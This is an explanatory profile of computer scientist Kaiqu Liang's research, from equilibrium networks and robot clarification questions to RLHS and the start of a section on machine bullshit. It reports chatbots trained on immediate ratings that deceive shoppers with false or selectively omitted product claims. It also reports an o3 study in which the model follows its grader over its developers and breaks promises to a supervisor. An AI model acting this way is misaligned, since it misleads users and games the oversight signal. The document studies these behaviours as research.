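# Kaiqu Liang: education, doctoral research at Princeton and work on honesty in language models

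## Who is Kaiqu Liang, and what did he study before Princeton?

Kaiqu Liang is a computer scientist who studies how to make robots and chatbots safe for the people who rely on them. He began a PhD in computer science at Princeton University in August 2022. His adviser is Jaime Fernández Fisac, who heads the university's Safe Robotics Lab. Liang also works closely with Tom Griffiths, of the computer science and psychology departments. His Princeton papers deal mainly with robots that ask questions when an instruction is unclear and with chatbots that learn to mislead people when trained on human approval. His earlier work, in Toronto and Cambridge, was on neural networks that can run longer on harder problems, and on video search.

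In July 2026 the Association for Computational Linguistics published *RLHS*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), a paper on training chatbots with ratings that people give after seeing a simulated outcome of the chatbot's advice. Liang is its first author, and he was probably still a doctoral student at the time. This is an inference from the lack of any notice of his thesis defence. The Safe Robotics Lab announces its members' defences in its news, including Haimin Hu's in August 2025 and Zixu Zhang's in April 2026, but it had announced none for Liang by the end of July 2026. His name is also missing from the ten most recent entries in Princeton Computer Science's *Final Public Oral* list of defences, which run from November 2025 to 6 May 2026. Neither source records an internship or a job for him. On his home page Liang calls himself a third-year student, but the newest item there dates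 from December 2024, so the description fits the academic year 2024–25.

He did his undergraduate degree at the University of Toronto from September 2017 to May 2021, specialising in computer science with a major in statistics and a minor in mathematics. Roger Grosse and Sven Dickinson advised him. He was also a student researcher under Grosse at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. From October 2021 to August 2022 he studied for an MPhil in machine learning and machine intelligence at the University of Cambridge, advised by Samuel Albanie and Bill Byrne. He went straight from Cambridge to Princeton.

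### Equilibrium models

Liang's two papers with Grosse concern a common weakness of neural networks, which do well on problems like those in their training data and badly on harder or more unusual ones. This is partly because a standard network sends every input through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and so uses as much computation on an easy problem as on a hard one.

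An equilibrium model applies a single block of layers over and over. If x is the input, z the network's internal state and f the block, each pass computes a new state, f(x, z), from the old one. The aim is to reach a fixed point, a state that the block leaves unchanged, so that f(x, z) = z. The input has to go in again on every pass, because otherwise a network that settled into the same state from every starting point would give the same answer to every problem. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) had shown in *Deep Equilibrium Models* how to find the fixed point directly with a root-finding algorithm, which is equivalent to running an infinitely deep network whose layers all share the same weights.

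Liang began working on deep equilibrium models as an undergraduate. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Deep Equilibrium Models*, a 2021 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Liang, Anil and colleagues found that these models outperform fixed-depth networks when the test data differ from the training data. In one task, the models learned to read slightly blurred handwritten digits and then had to read badly blurred ones.

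The sequel, *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (2022), proposed path independence as the reason. Liang, Cem Anil and Ashwini Pokle contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with other colleagues. A network is path independent if, for a given input, it ends up in the same state wherever its internal state starts. The paper illustrates this with two rules for updating a number. Under the rule "add one", the result depends on the starting number and the number of steps. Under the rule "add one, then halve", the result approaches 1 from any starting number. For example, starting at 9 gives 5, 3, 2, 1.5, and starting at −7 gives −3, −1, 0, 0.5.

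This matters for hard problems because they need more steps. If a network is path-independent, extra passes bring it closer to its final state, so a user can let it run for longer. A path-dependent network has no such final state, so it may give good answers after the number of passes it used in training and then worse ones if it keeps running.

To measure the property, Anil and colleagues ran a network on one input until it settled, then ran it on the same input again, this time starting from the state it had reached on a different input. They compared the directions of the two final states. A score of 1 means the directions match exactly.

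In one test, the team trained networks on 50,000 mazes, 9 squares by 9, to draw the best path from start to finish, and then tried them on mazes of 13 by 13. A path-independent network, with a score of 1.00, reached 100% accuracy on the larger mazes. A path-dependent one, with a score of 0.32, reached 87.12%. The researchers then searched for starting states that would throw each network off course. They found states that reduced the path-dependent network's accuracy to zero, but none that lowered the other's from 100%. In another task, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports, at each position, whether the count of ones so far is odd or even. After training on strings of 32 digits, the path-independent network scored 100% on strings of 64, and the path-dependent one scored 66.66%.

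However, these pairs of networks differ in more than path independence. In the maze comparison, the successful network was trained with 32 passes and could use up to 500 in the test. The other was trained with 8 and used 12 in the test, the number at which it did best. We therefore can't tell from this comparison alone how much of the difference in performance is due to path independence and how much to the number of training passes.

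A further experiment gives stronger evidence for the claim. The team retrained twelve networks for the odd-or-even task, half of them with 6 passes in training and half with 32. The only change was that about half of the training examples started from random noise instead of zeros, which pushes a network towards path independence. Both the scores and the accuracy rose. When the researchers instead added a penalty for path independence, both fell. Some of the networks trained with noise still did poorly with the number of passes used in training, but with more passes they became perfect on strings of the training length and nearly perfect on longer ones.

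The score was also useful on single problems. When a network reached the same state from different starting points, its answer was usually right, so the check can flag doubtful answers without an answer key. It is less certain how far the finding extends, because the detailed analysis covers only the mazes and the strings, with briefer checks on three other tasks, including the blurred digits. Anil and colleagues also noted that the benefit of extra computation is less clear for tasks like recognising images than for puzzles that plainly need more steps as they grow.

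### Searching for a video by answering questions

Liang's adviser at Cambridge, Albanie, worked on video search, and the two wrote a paper on it, in which they thanked Byrne for his comments. *Simple Baselines for Interactive Video Retrieval with Questions and Answers* (Liang and Albanie, 2023) appeared at the International Conference on Computer Vision, when Liang was already at Princeton.

Most video search gives the user one attempt. If someone types "a man is singing" and hundreds of videos match, the right one may be far down the ranking. Liang and Albanie's system responds with a question. In its simplest version, it looks for an object in the query. If the object is a person or an animal, the system asks what it is doing and where; if it is a lamp or a table, the system asks only where it is. It then adds the answer to the query, ranks the videos again and asks something else, for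 up to six rounds. Each added detail pushes down videos that matched the first description but not the new one. Because people tend to describe one moment of a clip, the answers also add parts of the video that the first query left out, such as the singing man walking down a street afterwards.

On MSR-VTT, a standard collection of YouTube clips, asking the user questions raised the share of searches in which the right video came first from 43.3% to 67.9%. The share rose from 44.2% to 74.2% on a second collection, MSVD, and from 27.3% to 39.5% on a third, AVSD. Oddly, the hand-written rules did better than a large language model that made up its own questions and reached 62.2% on MSR-VTT. Most of that model's gain came from simply asking the user what objects were in the scene. Without this, the figure was 47.6%, barely above the 47.0% that Liang and Albanie obtained with their reconstruction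 of an earlier question-and-answer system.

A second AI model with access to the target video answered the questions in these searches in place of a human user. This made the experiment cheap to run and avoided the need to collect real conversations, but it probably overstates how well the system works, because a person who half remembers a clip cannot look at it to check the colour of a shirt. The simulated user also made mistakes, such as reporting a baseball glove in a clip that did not seem to show baseball, though a nearly correct answer could still help the search. Liang and Albanie brought in four people only to time their answers, which took 5.7 seconds per question on average. It remained unclear whether the questions would help real users as much.

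In introspective planning, Liang's first project on robots at Princeton, the robot also asks questions to find out what a person wants, but it must first work out whether it needs to ask.

### The Safe Robotics Lab

Fisac joined the Princeton faculty in August 2020 from Waymo, where he had worked on safety and on how autonomous vehicles interact with people. According to the Safe Robotics Lab, his interests range from drones and cars to the large-scale algorithms that influence what billions of people think and do. That range helps explain how a student in a robotics lab came to write about chatbots. When Liang arrived, his stated interest was robots that use language, handle uncertainty and interact safely with people.

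The lab's members want safety to mean "more than a low probability of failure", so they use control theory and game theory to try to prove in advance that a machine will avoid certain accidents. Control theory deals with steering a system so that it stays within limits. An engineer can use equations for how a car moves and brakes to work out the situations from which it can still avoid a collision, and can program it never to leave them. Game theory deals with choices whose results depend on what others choose. The lab uses it because pedestrians and other drivers react to the car, and a proof that treated them as fixed obstacles would be of little use. Even a sound proof covers only the behaviour that its equations describe, so the guarantee depends on how accurately they model the car and the people around it.

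Liang contributed to one project of this kind, *Who Plays First?* (2024), which Haimin Hu and Gabriele Dragotto led. When robots have to cross the same space, each can plan around those that have already chosen their routes, and the order in which they choose affects how well the group does. The team's algorithm, Branch and Play, finds the best order. Liang has also been a teaching assistant for Princeton's courses on intelligent robotic systems and the ethics of computing.

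### Language models and human feedback

His own projects at Princeton use language models instead, for which nobody has equations like those that describe a braking car. A language model is a neural network that produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.95 and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probabilities reflect patterns in the training text, and no step checks whether the resulting sentence is true.

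Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower task or signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the signal is people's preferences. Evaluators rate a model's answers or choose the better of two. Usually, a second network learns to predict their judgments, and the developers adjust the language model's weights to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely.

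RLHF thus trains a model to do what evaluators approve of, which may not be what helps them. Whether the two match depends a lot on when evaluators give their rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in the first version of *RLHS* that most RLHF systems use immediate feedback. The evaluator judges the conversation as soon as it ends, before anyone knows its consequences. A shopper, for example, would rate a sales assistant's advice before trying the product.

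## How did Liang make robots ask when an instruction is unclear?

Before he studied human feedback, Liang worked on robots that use a language model to plan. Suppose there is a Coke and a Pepsi on the counter and someone who wants the Pepsi says "Bring me that soda". The instruction fits both cans, and the model may choose the Coke, perhaps because its training text is biased towards Coke. Some mistakes are dangerous. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave might pick a metal one. A robot could avoid most of these errors by asking about everything, but then it would be little help.

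In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) tried to make a robot ask only when an instruction is unclear. They presented the work at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Their method built on KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) had developed at Princeton and Google DeepMind in *Robots That Ask For Help*.

### Planning from worked examples

Both methods turn planning into a multiple-choice question. The language model is given a description of the scene and the instruction, and generates several possible plans. The software gives each plan a letter and adds one more choice, "an option not listed here". The model then answers with a single letter, and the probability it assigns to each letter serves as its confidence in that plan. Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences would make long plans look less likely than short ones, because a sentence's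 probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each letter is a single token, so the length of a plan doesn't skew the comparison.

In introspective planning, the model also writes an explanation before it chooses, and it has worked examples to follow. Liang and his co-authors prepared a knowledge base of 400 such examples. For each one, they gave the model the scene, the instruction and the correct options, and the model explained why those options were correct. The prompt included a sample in which the instruction is "Put that drink in the top drawer" and an orange soda and a Pepsi are on the counter. Two options are correct, one for each drink, and the explanation is that the instruction does not specify which drink the person means.

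When a new instruction arrives, the software converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the three stored instructions with the most similar embeddings. It adds those three cases and their explanations to the prompt. For example, when the instruction was to dry an iPad in the microwave, the software retrieved cases about drying a shirt in a microwave, warming food on a plate, and choosing between a metal and a plastic bowl. The model then wrote that microwaving an electronic device is unsafe and chose "an option not listed here". The method doesn't change the model's weights, so it works with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain.

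The last step has two versions. In direct prediction, the model lists the options it predicts are valid. The robot acts if the list has one option and asks if it has several. The other version uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of options with a chosen probability of containing the right one.

### How conformal prediction decides when to ask

A language model's confidence is often misleading, so conformal prediction first checks it against cases with known answers. Each case gets a score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right option. A high score means the model gave the right option a low probability.

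To find the threshold q, sort the scores of the N cases from smallest to largest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where 1 − ε is the target success rate. Liang and his co-authors used 400 cases and a target of 85%, so their threshold is the 341st smallest score (401 × 0.85 = 340.85). If a new case comes from the same mix of situations as the old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 401 places among theirs. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st score is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%.

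Suppose the 341st score is 0.85, which matches the target only by coincidence. The robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. If the model assigns 0.55 to the Coke, 0.35 to the Pepsi and 0.04 to an apple, both sodas stay in the set and the robot asks which one the person wants. If it assigns 0.90 to the Coke and 0.06 to the Pepsi, only the Coke stays and the robot fetches it.

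With the textbook calculation, an unlucky sample of 400 cases could leave the real success rate a few points below 85%, so both KnowNo and introspective planning adjust the threshold to have a 99% chance of reaching the target.

The guarantee holds even for a model that reasons badly, but such a model makes the robot ask too often. If the model often gives the right option a confidence of only 0.03, the cut-off must fall to about that level, which leaves many wrong options in the set. Explanations help because they tend to raise the model's confidence in the right option. Liang and colleagues found that the threshold score q was lower with introspective planning than with KnowNo. A lower q means a higher confidence cut-off, so the robot could drop more wrong options and still meet the target.

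The guarantee covers only whether the set includes what the user wants, and it allows for failure in 15% of cases. It also assumes that the user answers the robot's question correctly.

### Did it work?

Earlier work had measured how often the robot's set of options included what the user wanted and how often the robot asked for help. A robot can do well on these measures and still ask bad questions. If someone asks for a soda and the robot offers a Coke, a Sprite or an apple, the attempt counts as a success because the drink they wanted is on the list. Liang and his co-authors therefore also measured how often the set matched the valid options exactly, how often the robot asked about a clear instruction, and how often it was wrong when it was certain.

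They also wrote a new test, Safe Mobile Manipulation, which adds hazards such as plastic trays and ovens to ordinary kitchen requests. These are the results on its 200 test cases with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo:

| Measure | KnowNo (conformal) | Introspective planning (conformal) | Introspective planning (direct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set includes what the user wants | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Set matches the valid options exactly | 37.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |
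| Unnecessary questions, as a share of clear instructions | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Errors, as a share of cases where the robot was certain | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Robot certain about an unsafe action | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The clearest gain is in unnecessary questions. KnowNo asked for clarification on 40 of 78 clear instructions, while introspective planning with conformal prediction did so on 5.

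Introspective planning probably made about as many confident errors as KnowNo, while acting correctly without help much more often. Its error rate was lower because each rate is a share of the cases in which the robot did not ask for help, and introspective planning asked less often. KnowNo asked in 77.5% of cases and introspective planning in 63.0%, which leaves about 45 and 74 cases without a request for help, and roughly 16 confident errors for each method.

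The conformal versions differ by only one unsafe action, three against two, which is too small a difference to rank them on safety. In a separate set of 200 safety-critical cases, 64% of KnowNo's option sets included something unsafe, compared with 6% for introspective planning with direct prediction. However, this comparison mixes conformal and direct prediction, and a plain prompt with direct prediction and no explanations already reduced the figure to 31%.

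Most of introspective planning's improvement over a plain prompt seems to come from showing the model the correct answers while it writes its examples. With direct prediction throughout, the plain prompt produced exact sets in 73.5% of cases on the main test. Asking the model to reason step by step raised this to 79.0%, and retrieving explanations it had written without seeing the correct answers raised it to 81.5%. Introspective planning reached 93.0%. People have to supply the correct answers, but not very many. In tests with the older GPT-3.5, performance improved little beyond about 200 stored cases.

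The method also worked fairly well with unfamiliar objects and instructions. On 100 new scenes, direct prediction with GPT-4 Turbo gave exact sets 84% of the time. All these experiments used written scenes and ran on a laptop, so they tested the choice of plan, not whether a robot could carry it out.

### Limits and later work

The best results in the table come with no guarantee, and Liang and his co-authors listed the gap between direct and conformal prediction as the first limitation of their work. A second is that their conformal method treats the options as mutually exclusive. When three drinks fit a request equally well, the model's confidence is split among them, so each gets at most about a third, even if the model has understood the request perfectly. The researchers tried a version that judges whole sets of valid options together, but it was too cautious to be useful. They also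 warned that their method can't tell different kinds of uncertainty apart, which could make it unsafe to rely on where mistakes are serious.

Later researchers took up this last problem. In *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025) separately estimated whether the instruction is clear, whether the task is familiar and whether the plan is likely to succeed. In simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks, their combined estimate tracked success more closely than KnowNo or introspective planning did. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) dropped KnowNo's assumption that a robot can carry out any plan it chooses. Their system predicts the outcomes of several possible movements and uses conformal prediction to choose between acting, asking a question and requesting help to improve the robot's skills. The robot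 needs the third option when it understands the instruction but can't carry it out, for example because it can't fit the block into the hole.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of questions or make them more useful. *CoFineLLM* (2025) describes a way to fine-tune the planner to produce smaller conformal sets. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026), the robot moves to get a better view as part of working out what the person means. Asking only helps if someone gives a good answer. In a small test in *OntoPlan* (2026), the system reached the goal in 8 of 10 ambiguous tasks when users answered its questions, but in only 1 of 10 with a fixed automatic reply. Newer models still need such methods. *CLARA* (November 2026) reports that models that handle both images and text still overestimate how well they understand vague commands unless given specific guidance.

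Liang himself later reused introspective planning to simulate shoppers in his research on chatbots.

### Two other papers from 2024

Liang was the fourth of six authors on the lab's project about robots that have to cross the same space, and Zhang was the third. *Who Plays First?* (Hu, Dragotto and colleagues, 2024) defines the best order for choosing routes as the one with the best total result for the group. Eight aircraft can go in 40,320 different orders, too many to check in real time. The team's algorithm, Branch and Play, starts with partial orders, in which some aircraft have a place and the rest ignore one another. Ignoring other aircraft makes planning easier, so a partial order should do at least as well as any full order that begins the same way. If it already does worse than the best full order found so far, the algorithm can discard every order that begins with it. In simulations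 with six aircraft, the whole group arrived in 22.2 seconds on average, against 31.8 under a first-come, first-served rule. Simulated drones got into formation in 67 seconds, against 89 with a random order. The team also used the algorithm to coordinate four miniature trucks, one of which gave way at a roundabout against the usual traffic rules because this let two others through without waiting. The proof that Branch and Play finds the best order requires an exact calculation of each group of routes. The experiments used a faster method that finds good routes but not always the best ones, so the guarantee does not fully apply to them. Branch and Play also covers only robots that affect one another solely through the risk of collision.

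The other paper, on which Liang was seventh of 13 authors, introduced CharXiv, a test of how well AI models read charts. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) suspected that existing tests were too easy because their charts and questions followed a few templates. When they reworded the questions on one set of charts, the accuracy of one openly available model fell by 34.5 percentage points. They selected 2,323 charts from scientific papers for CharXiv, and people wrote or checked every question. Some questions ask for basic details such as an axis label. A quarter of these have no answer in the chart, to test whether a model will respond that there is none. The harder questions require reasoning across several parts of the chart. On these, the best model at the time, GPT-4o, scored 47.1%, the best open model 29.2% and people 80.5%. Models have since scored higher than people on the harder questions.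 By May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached 93.2%, according to the score tracker LLM Stats.

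## Why did he turn to chatbots, and what did he find about human feedback?

Liang took up chatbots gradually. When he started at Princeton in 2022, the Safe Robotics Lab described his interest as robots that use language. By 13 May 2024, when he took his general exam, a required step partway through the PhD, his subject was AI safety more broadly. According to Princeton University's notice of the exam, *Towards human-centered AI safety* (2024), he wanted to treat people's needs as hard constraints, limits that an AI system may not cross whatever it would gain.

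On his home page, Liang asks whether people underestimate how language models subtly influence their daily decisions, and whether they realise that some harms may appear long after a conversation. He also asks there how useful language models are for planning a robot's actions, so he had not dropped robotics when he took up the new subject. His work on the two overlapped, with the first version of *RLHS* appearing at a workshop of the same NeurIPS conference as his work on introspective planning.

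He doesn't explain there why he took up chatbots. One plausible reason, inferred from his questions, is that a chatbot's mistakes can be harder to notice than a robot's. A person knows at once if a robot brings a Coke instead of a Pepsi, but may be pleased with a chatbot's bad advice until they have acted on it.

Besides Fisac, Liang had three co-authors on *RLHS*. Haimin Hu, who had co-led the project on robots that have to cross the same space, combines game theory, machine learning and control theory to make autonomous systems safe around people. He earned his doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at Princeton in 2025. According to xLAB's profile *Haimin Hu*, he then became a postdoctoral researcher at xLAB, at the University of Pennsylvania, and is due to join Johns Hopkins University as an assistant professor of computer science. Ryan Liu, a student of the third co-author,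 Griffiths, uses cognitive science to understand and apply language models, according to Princeton University's notice of his general exam, *From Overthinking to Simulation* (2025). Griffiths directs Princeton's Computational Cognitive Science Lab, which studies the mathematical foundations of human thought, and the Princeton Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence. Cognitive science is relevant to *RLHS* because the paper's argument depends on what a person believes at the end of a conversation.

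### Rating a forecast

Someone who rates a chatbot's advice straight after the conversation has to guess how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. It can earn a higher rating by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic, and training on the ratings rewards both. On the project's website, Liang and colleagues describe the second as manipulating the evaluator's beliefs or emotions. The problem is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

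Their remedy is to show evaluators an outcome before they give a rating. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and some of them would harm people, so reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) uses a language model as a "world model" to predict what would happen after the user acts on the advice.

Liang and colleagues define the user's benefit as the sum of the rewards that follow the conversation:

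U = Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t; θ), for t from k to k + N

The conversation ends at step k, and N is the number of later steps that count. The reward r depends on the state of the world s, the user's action a and the user's preferences θ. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

Let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation, and let EU(s, z; θ) be the benefit they can expect if the world is in state s and they act on what they believe. In slightly simplified notation, the two values are:

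Foresight value = the average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from b(s | z)

Hindsight value = the average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from P(s | w)

The user's state of mind z affects EU in both formulas, because a misled user acts differently and the score has to count that. The foresight value takes s from the user's beliefs b, which the chatbot has just influenced, while the hindsight value takes s from the world model's beliefs P, which are based on its own information w. If the developers leave the conversation out of w, nothing the chatbot writes can change P.

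Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, gains 1 from a set that has it and loses 1 from a set that doesn't. The world model correctly estimates a 30% chance that a particular set has it, but the chatbot persuades the shopper that the chance is 90%. The foresight value of buying is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while the hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If an honest chatbot leads the shopper to buy nothing, it scores 0 on both. Honesty therefore earns the higher score only when the chatbot is trained on hindsight value.

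The world model doesn't have to be exact. If it put the chance at 40%, buying would still score −0.2. But at 60%, buying would score 0.2, and training would again favour talking the shopper into a television that probably lacks 8K. The chatbot can't cause such an error, so hindsight simulation removes the reward for distorting the forecast, but it favours honest advice only if the simulation is reasonably accurate.

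The team also worked out that, if each reward lies between 0 and 1, stopping the simulation after N steps can throw off the comparison between two chatbots by at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the largest possible total reward is 10, and this limit is 3.14 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The limit covers only the missing later steps, not mistakes in simulating the earlier ones.

### A shop with hidden product details

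The team tested the idea mainly in Marketplace, a simulated shop. Each scenario offers three versions of a product, such as a television or a dishwasher, with different prices and eight features. The assistant sees the whole product list, which may leave a feature unspecified. The buyer needs one specific feature but can't see which products have it, so they have to ask the assistant. In some scenarios the buyer can see the prices, and in some they want the cheapest suitable product.

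A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the buyer. The team adapted introspective planning to simulate the buyer's decisions, replacing a robot's actions with three products and the option "do not buy anything."

The same model supplied the training signal by choosing which of two shops gave better service. With immediate feedback, it chose right after the conversation, while with partial hindsight it was first told whether the product it had bought met its need. The team collected 10,000 of these comparisons and used them to fine-tune two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as shop assistants.

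The team measured how well the buyer did with a score called true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a product with the feature scores the lowest price among such products divided by the price the buyer paid. If two products have the feature and cost $400 and $500, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 400/500 = 0.8.

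Training on immediate feedback made simulated buyers more satisfied but worse off. The clearest case was Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, a widely used RLHF method. Satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Because only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, at least 71% of the buyers must have bought a product that lacked what they needed. Training with partial hindsight instead gave a satisfaction of 0.41 and a true utility of 0.18. Even a perfect assistant would average less than 1, since some scenarios contain no suitable product.

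The result also held with DPO, which trains directly on the comparisons instead of using a second network to predict judgments. True utility was −0.51 with immediate feedback and 0.18 with partial hindsight. The team found a similar pattern when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses. Less accurate simulations also helped. When the assistant's own small model simulated the outcomes in place of Llama-3.1-70B, true utility with PPO was still 0.12.

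In one conversation, a buyer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Two sets had it, at $1,860 and $1,438. A third cost $1,010, but the list didn't give its resolution. The assistant trained on immediate feedback recommended the third as an 8K set, and the buyer chose it. The assistant trained with partial hindsight correctly recommended the $1,438 set.

An assistant trained with partial hindsight could still give misleading advice. Another buyer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, preferably a cheap one. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant said that only the $950 model did, and the buyer bought it. This purchase scores 770/950, or 0.81, under the team's formula. Such a buyer learns that the dishwasher has the right racks but never finds out that the cheaper one has them too, so training gives the assistant little reason to mention it.

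Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) had analysed a similar problem in *When Your AI Deceives You*. They showed that RLHF can reward an AI system for hiding bad news when evaluators can't see everything that matters. Liang and colleagues treat their problem as different because the earlier analysis stops at the end of the interaction, while theirs follows what the user does next. But Marketplace doesn't cleanly separate the two problems, because a television's resolution is already a fact during the conversation, and a buyer who could see the product list would have little to forecast. A clearer test would use outcomes that nobody knows yet, such as whether a course leads to a job.

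### Did it help real people?

The team then recruited 200 people online and assigned each to one of ten shopping scenarios. Half dealt with a Llama-3-8B assistant trained on immediate feedback and half with one trained with partial hindsight. Participants could ask about the price and the feature they needed, and received replies the assistants had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their need, and participants gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which the team used to measure regret.

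| Measure | Immediate feedback (RLHF) | Hindsight simulation (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

At first, people rated the two assistants about equally. Once they knew the outcome, their average rating of the first assistant fell by more than a point, while their rating of the second hardly changed. The first assistant's initial ratings had no significant correlation with true utility, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had little sign that the assistant was misleading its customers.

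This is better evidence than the simulations, because people made the decisions and gave the ratings. But they weren't spending their own money, and there were only ten scenarios. The replies were also prepared in advance, so people in the same scenario who asked the same questions probably read much the same text. The difference in true utility was statistically significant (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸), so other people would probably respond similarly in these scenarios. The result is weaker evidence about other products and conversations.

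The team also checked whether training in the shop changed the models' behaviour elsewhere. These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B on TrustLLM, a collection of tests of how trustworthy language models are:

| TrustLLM measure | Before fine-tuning | After RLHF | After RLHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on hallucination tests (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Change in answers when the user's preference changes (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
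| Refusals to answer privacy-sensitive questions (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Private email addresses correctly disclosed, as a share of all responses (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

RLHS did best on all four, even though the model was fine-tuned only on shopping conversations. The harm from immediate feedback was small on most of them, and without margins of error it is hard to know which differences are real. The harm was larger on some tests in HaluEval, another benchmark, where models have to recognise made-up information. Accuracy on question answering there fell from 57% to 50% after RLHF but was 58% after RLHS, so on that test RLHS mainly avoided the damage and improved little on the original model.

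### How far the findings extend

A language model made all the comparisons used in training, so these experiments tested AI feedback as a stand-in for human feedback. To check the substitute, the team asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios. The language model agreed with the majority's choice of shop in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about once in 18 attempts.

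The assistants were also small models from 2023 and 2024, much weaker than the chatbots most people use now. Consequences are easy to simulate in a shop, where the main question is whether a product has a certain feature. The effects of advice about health or a career may take years to appear and depend on many other events. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture these long causal chains. They also note that the same outcome can be good for one person and bad for another, so simulations may need to account for individual users.

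The paper changed more in its first year than it did afterwards. In the 2024 workshop version, Liang and colleagues already reported results with both training methods and the study with people, but attributed the improvement to delaying feedback. In January 2025, they made the evaluator's forecast central to the argument but still defined the hindsight value by the rewards a user has already received. The June 2025 version bases that value on the AI's world model, which is closer to what the method does. Its abstract also adds the restaurant and course settings and the benchmarks. The Safe Robotics Lab announced the paper's acceptance in April 2026, and the paper appeared that July in *Findings of ACL*, a companion to the conference's main proceedings. In the published abstract, Liang and colleagues changed only the closing description of the benchmark results, from "robust alignment generalization"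 to "strong out-of-domain generalization".

That same month, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a related problem in a much more capable model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training. They wanted to know whether the model does what its developers want or what its grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers. Usually both lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers made them conflict. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents implying the reverse.

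Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor. Late in training, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, while the copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty broke it 9% of the time. Earlier in training, the figures were closer, at 40% and 24%. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model also sided with the grader more as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied.

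These graders were automated and most of the tasks involved code, so the results don't directly confirm what Liang found about shoppers' ratings, but they raise a question about his remedy. Hindsight gives the evaluator better information, so a chatbot has to give better advice to win approval. But Højmark and colleagues argue that a model that pursues its grader's approval may behave badly when no grader is present. If so, good advice learned through hindsight might not carry over to unsupervised use. The assistant in Liang's study, Llama-3-8B, did advise people well after training, but it is probably much less able than o3 to reason about who is grading it.

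*RLHS* also did not establish why the assistants made false claims. An assistant that wrongly describes a television as 8K may have misread the product list, or its training may have made its claims depend less on what the list contains. Liang studied this question in his work on machine bullshit.

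## What is "machine bullshit", and how well does the evidence support it?

In July 2025, Liang, Hu and colleagues argued in *Machine Bullshit* that the shop assistants made false claims because training on immediate feedback had weakened the link between their claims and the facts. Liang was again first author. Hu, Griffiths and Fisac had worked with him on *RLHS*, and Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, joined them. In January 2026, the project's website still cited the paper as a preprint.

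The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose essay *On Bullshit* (1986) distinguished bullshitters from liars. A liar tries to lead people away from what he believes is true, while a bullshitter cares about the effect of a statement and not about whether it is true. Bullshit can therefore be true by accident. A salesman who praises a car's reliability without having looked into it is bullshitting even if the car never breaks down. *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024) reduces Frankfurt's account to two conditions: the speaker doesn't care whether the assertion is true, and tries to hide this from the audience.

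Liang and his co-authors use "machine bullshit" for AI statements made with indifference to whether they are true. They wanted one term for behaviours that researchers had mostly studied separately, such as hallucination (confidently stating made-up information) and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user to please them). They measured four forms:

- Empty rhetoric is fluent language with no useful content, such as a claim that a red car combines "style, charm, and adventure".
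- Paltering misleads people with statements that are literally true. For example, an assistant might mention an investment fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risks.
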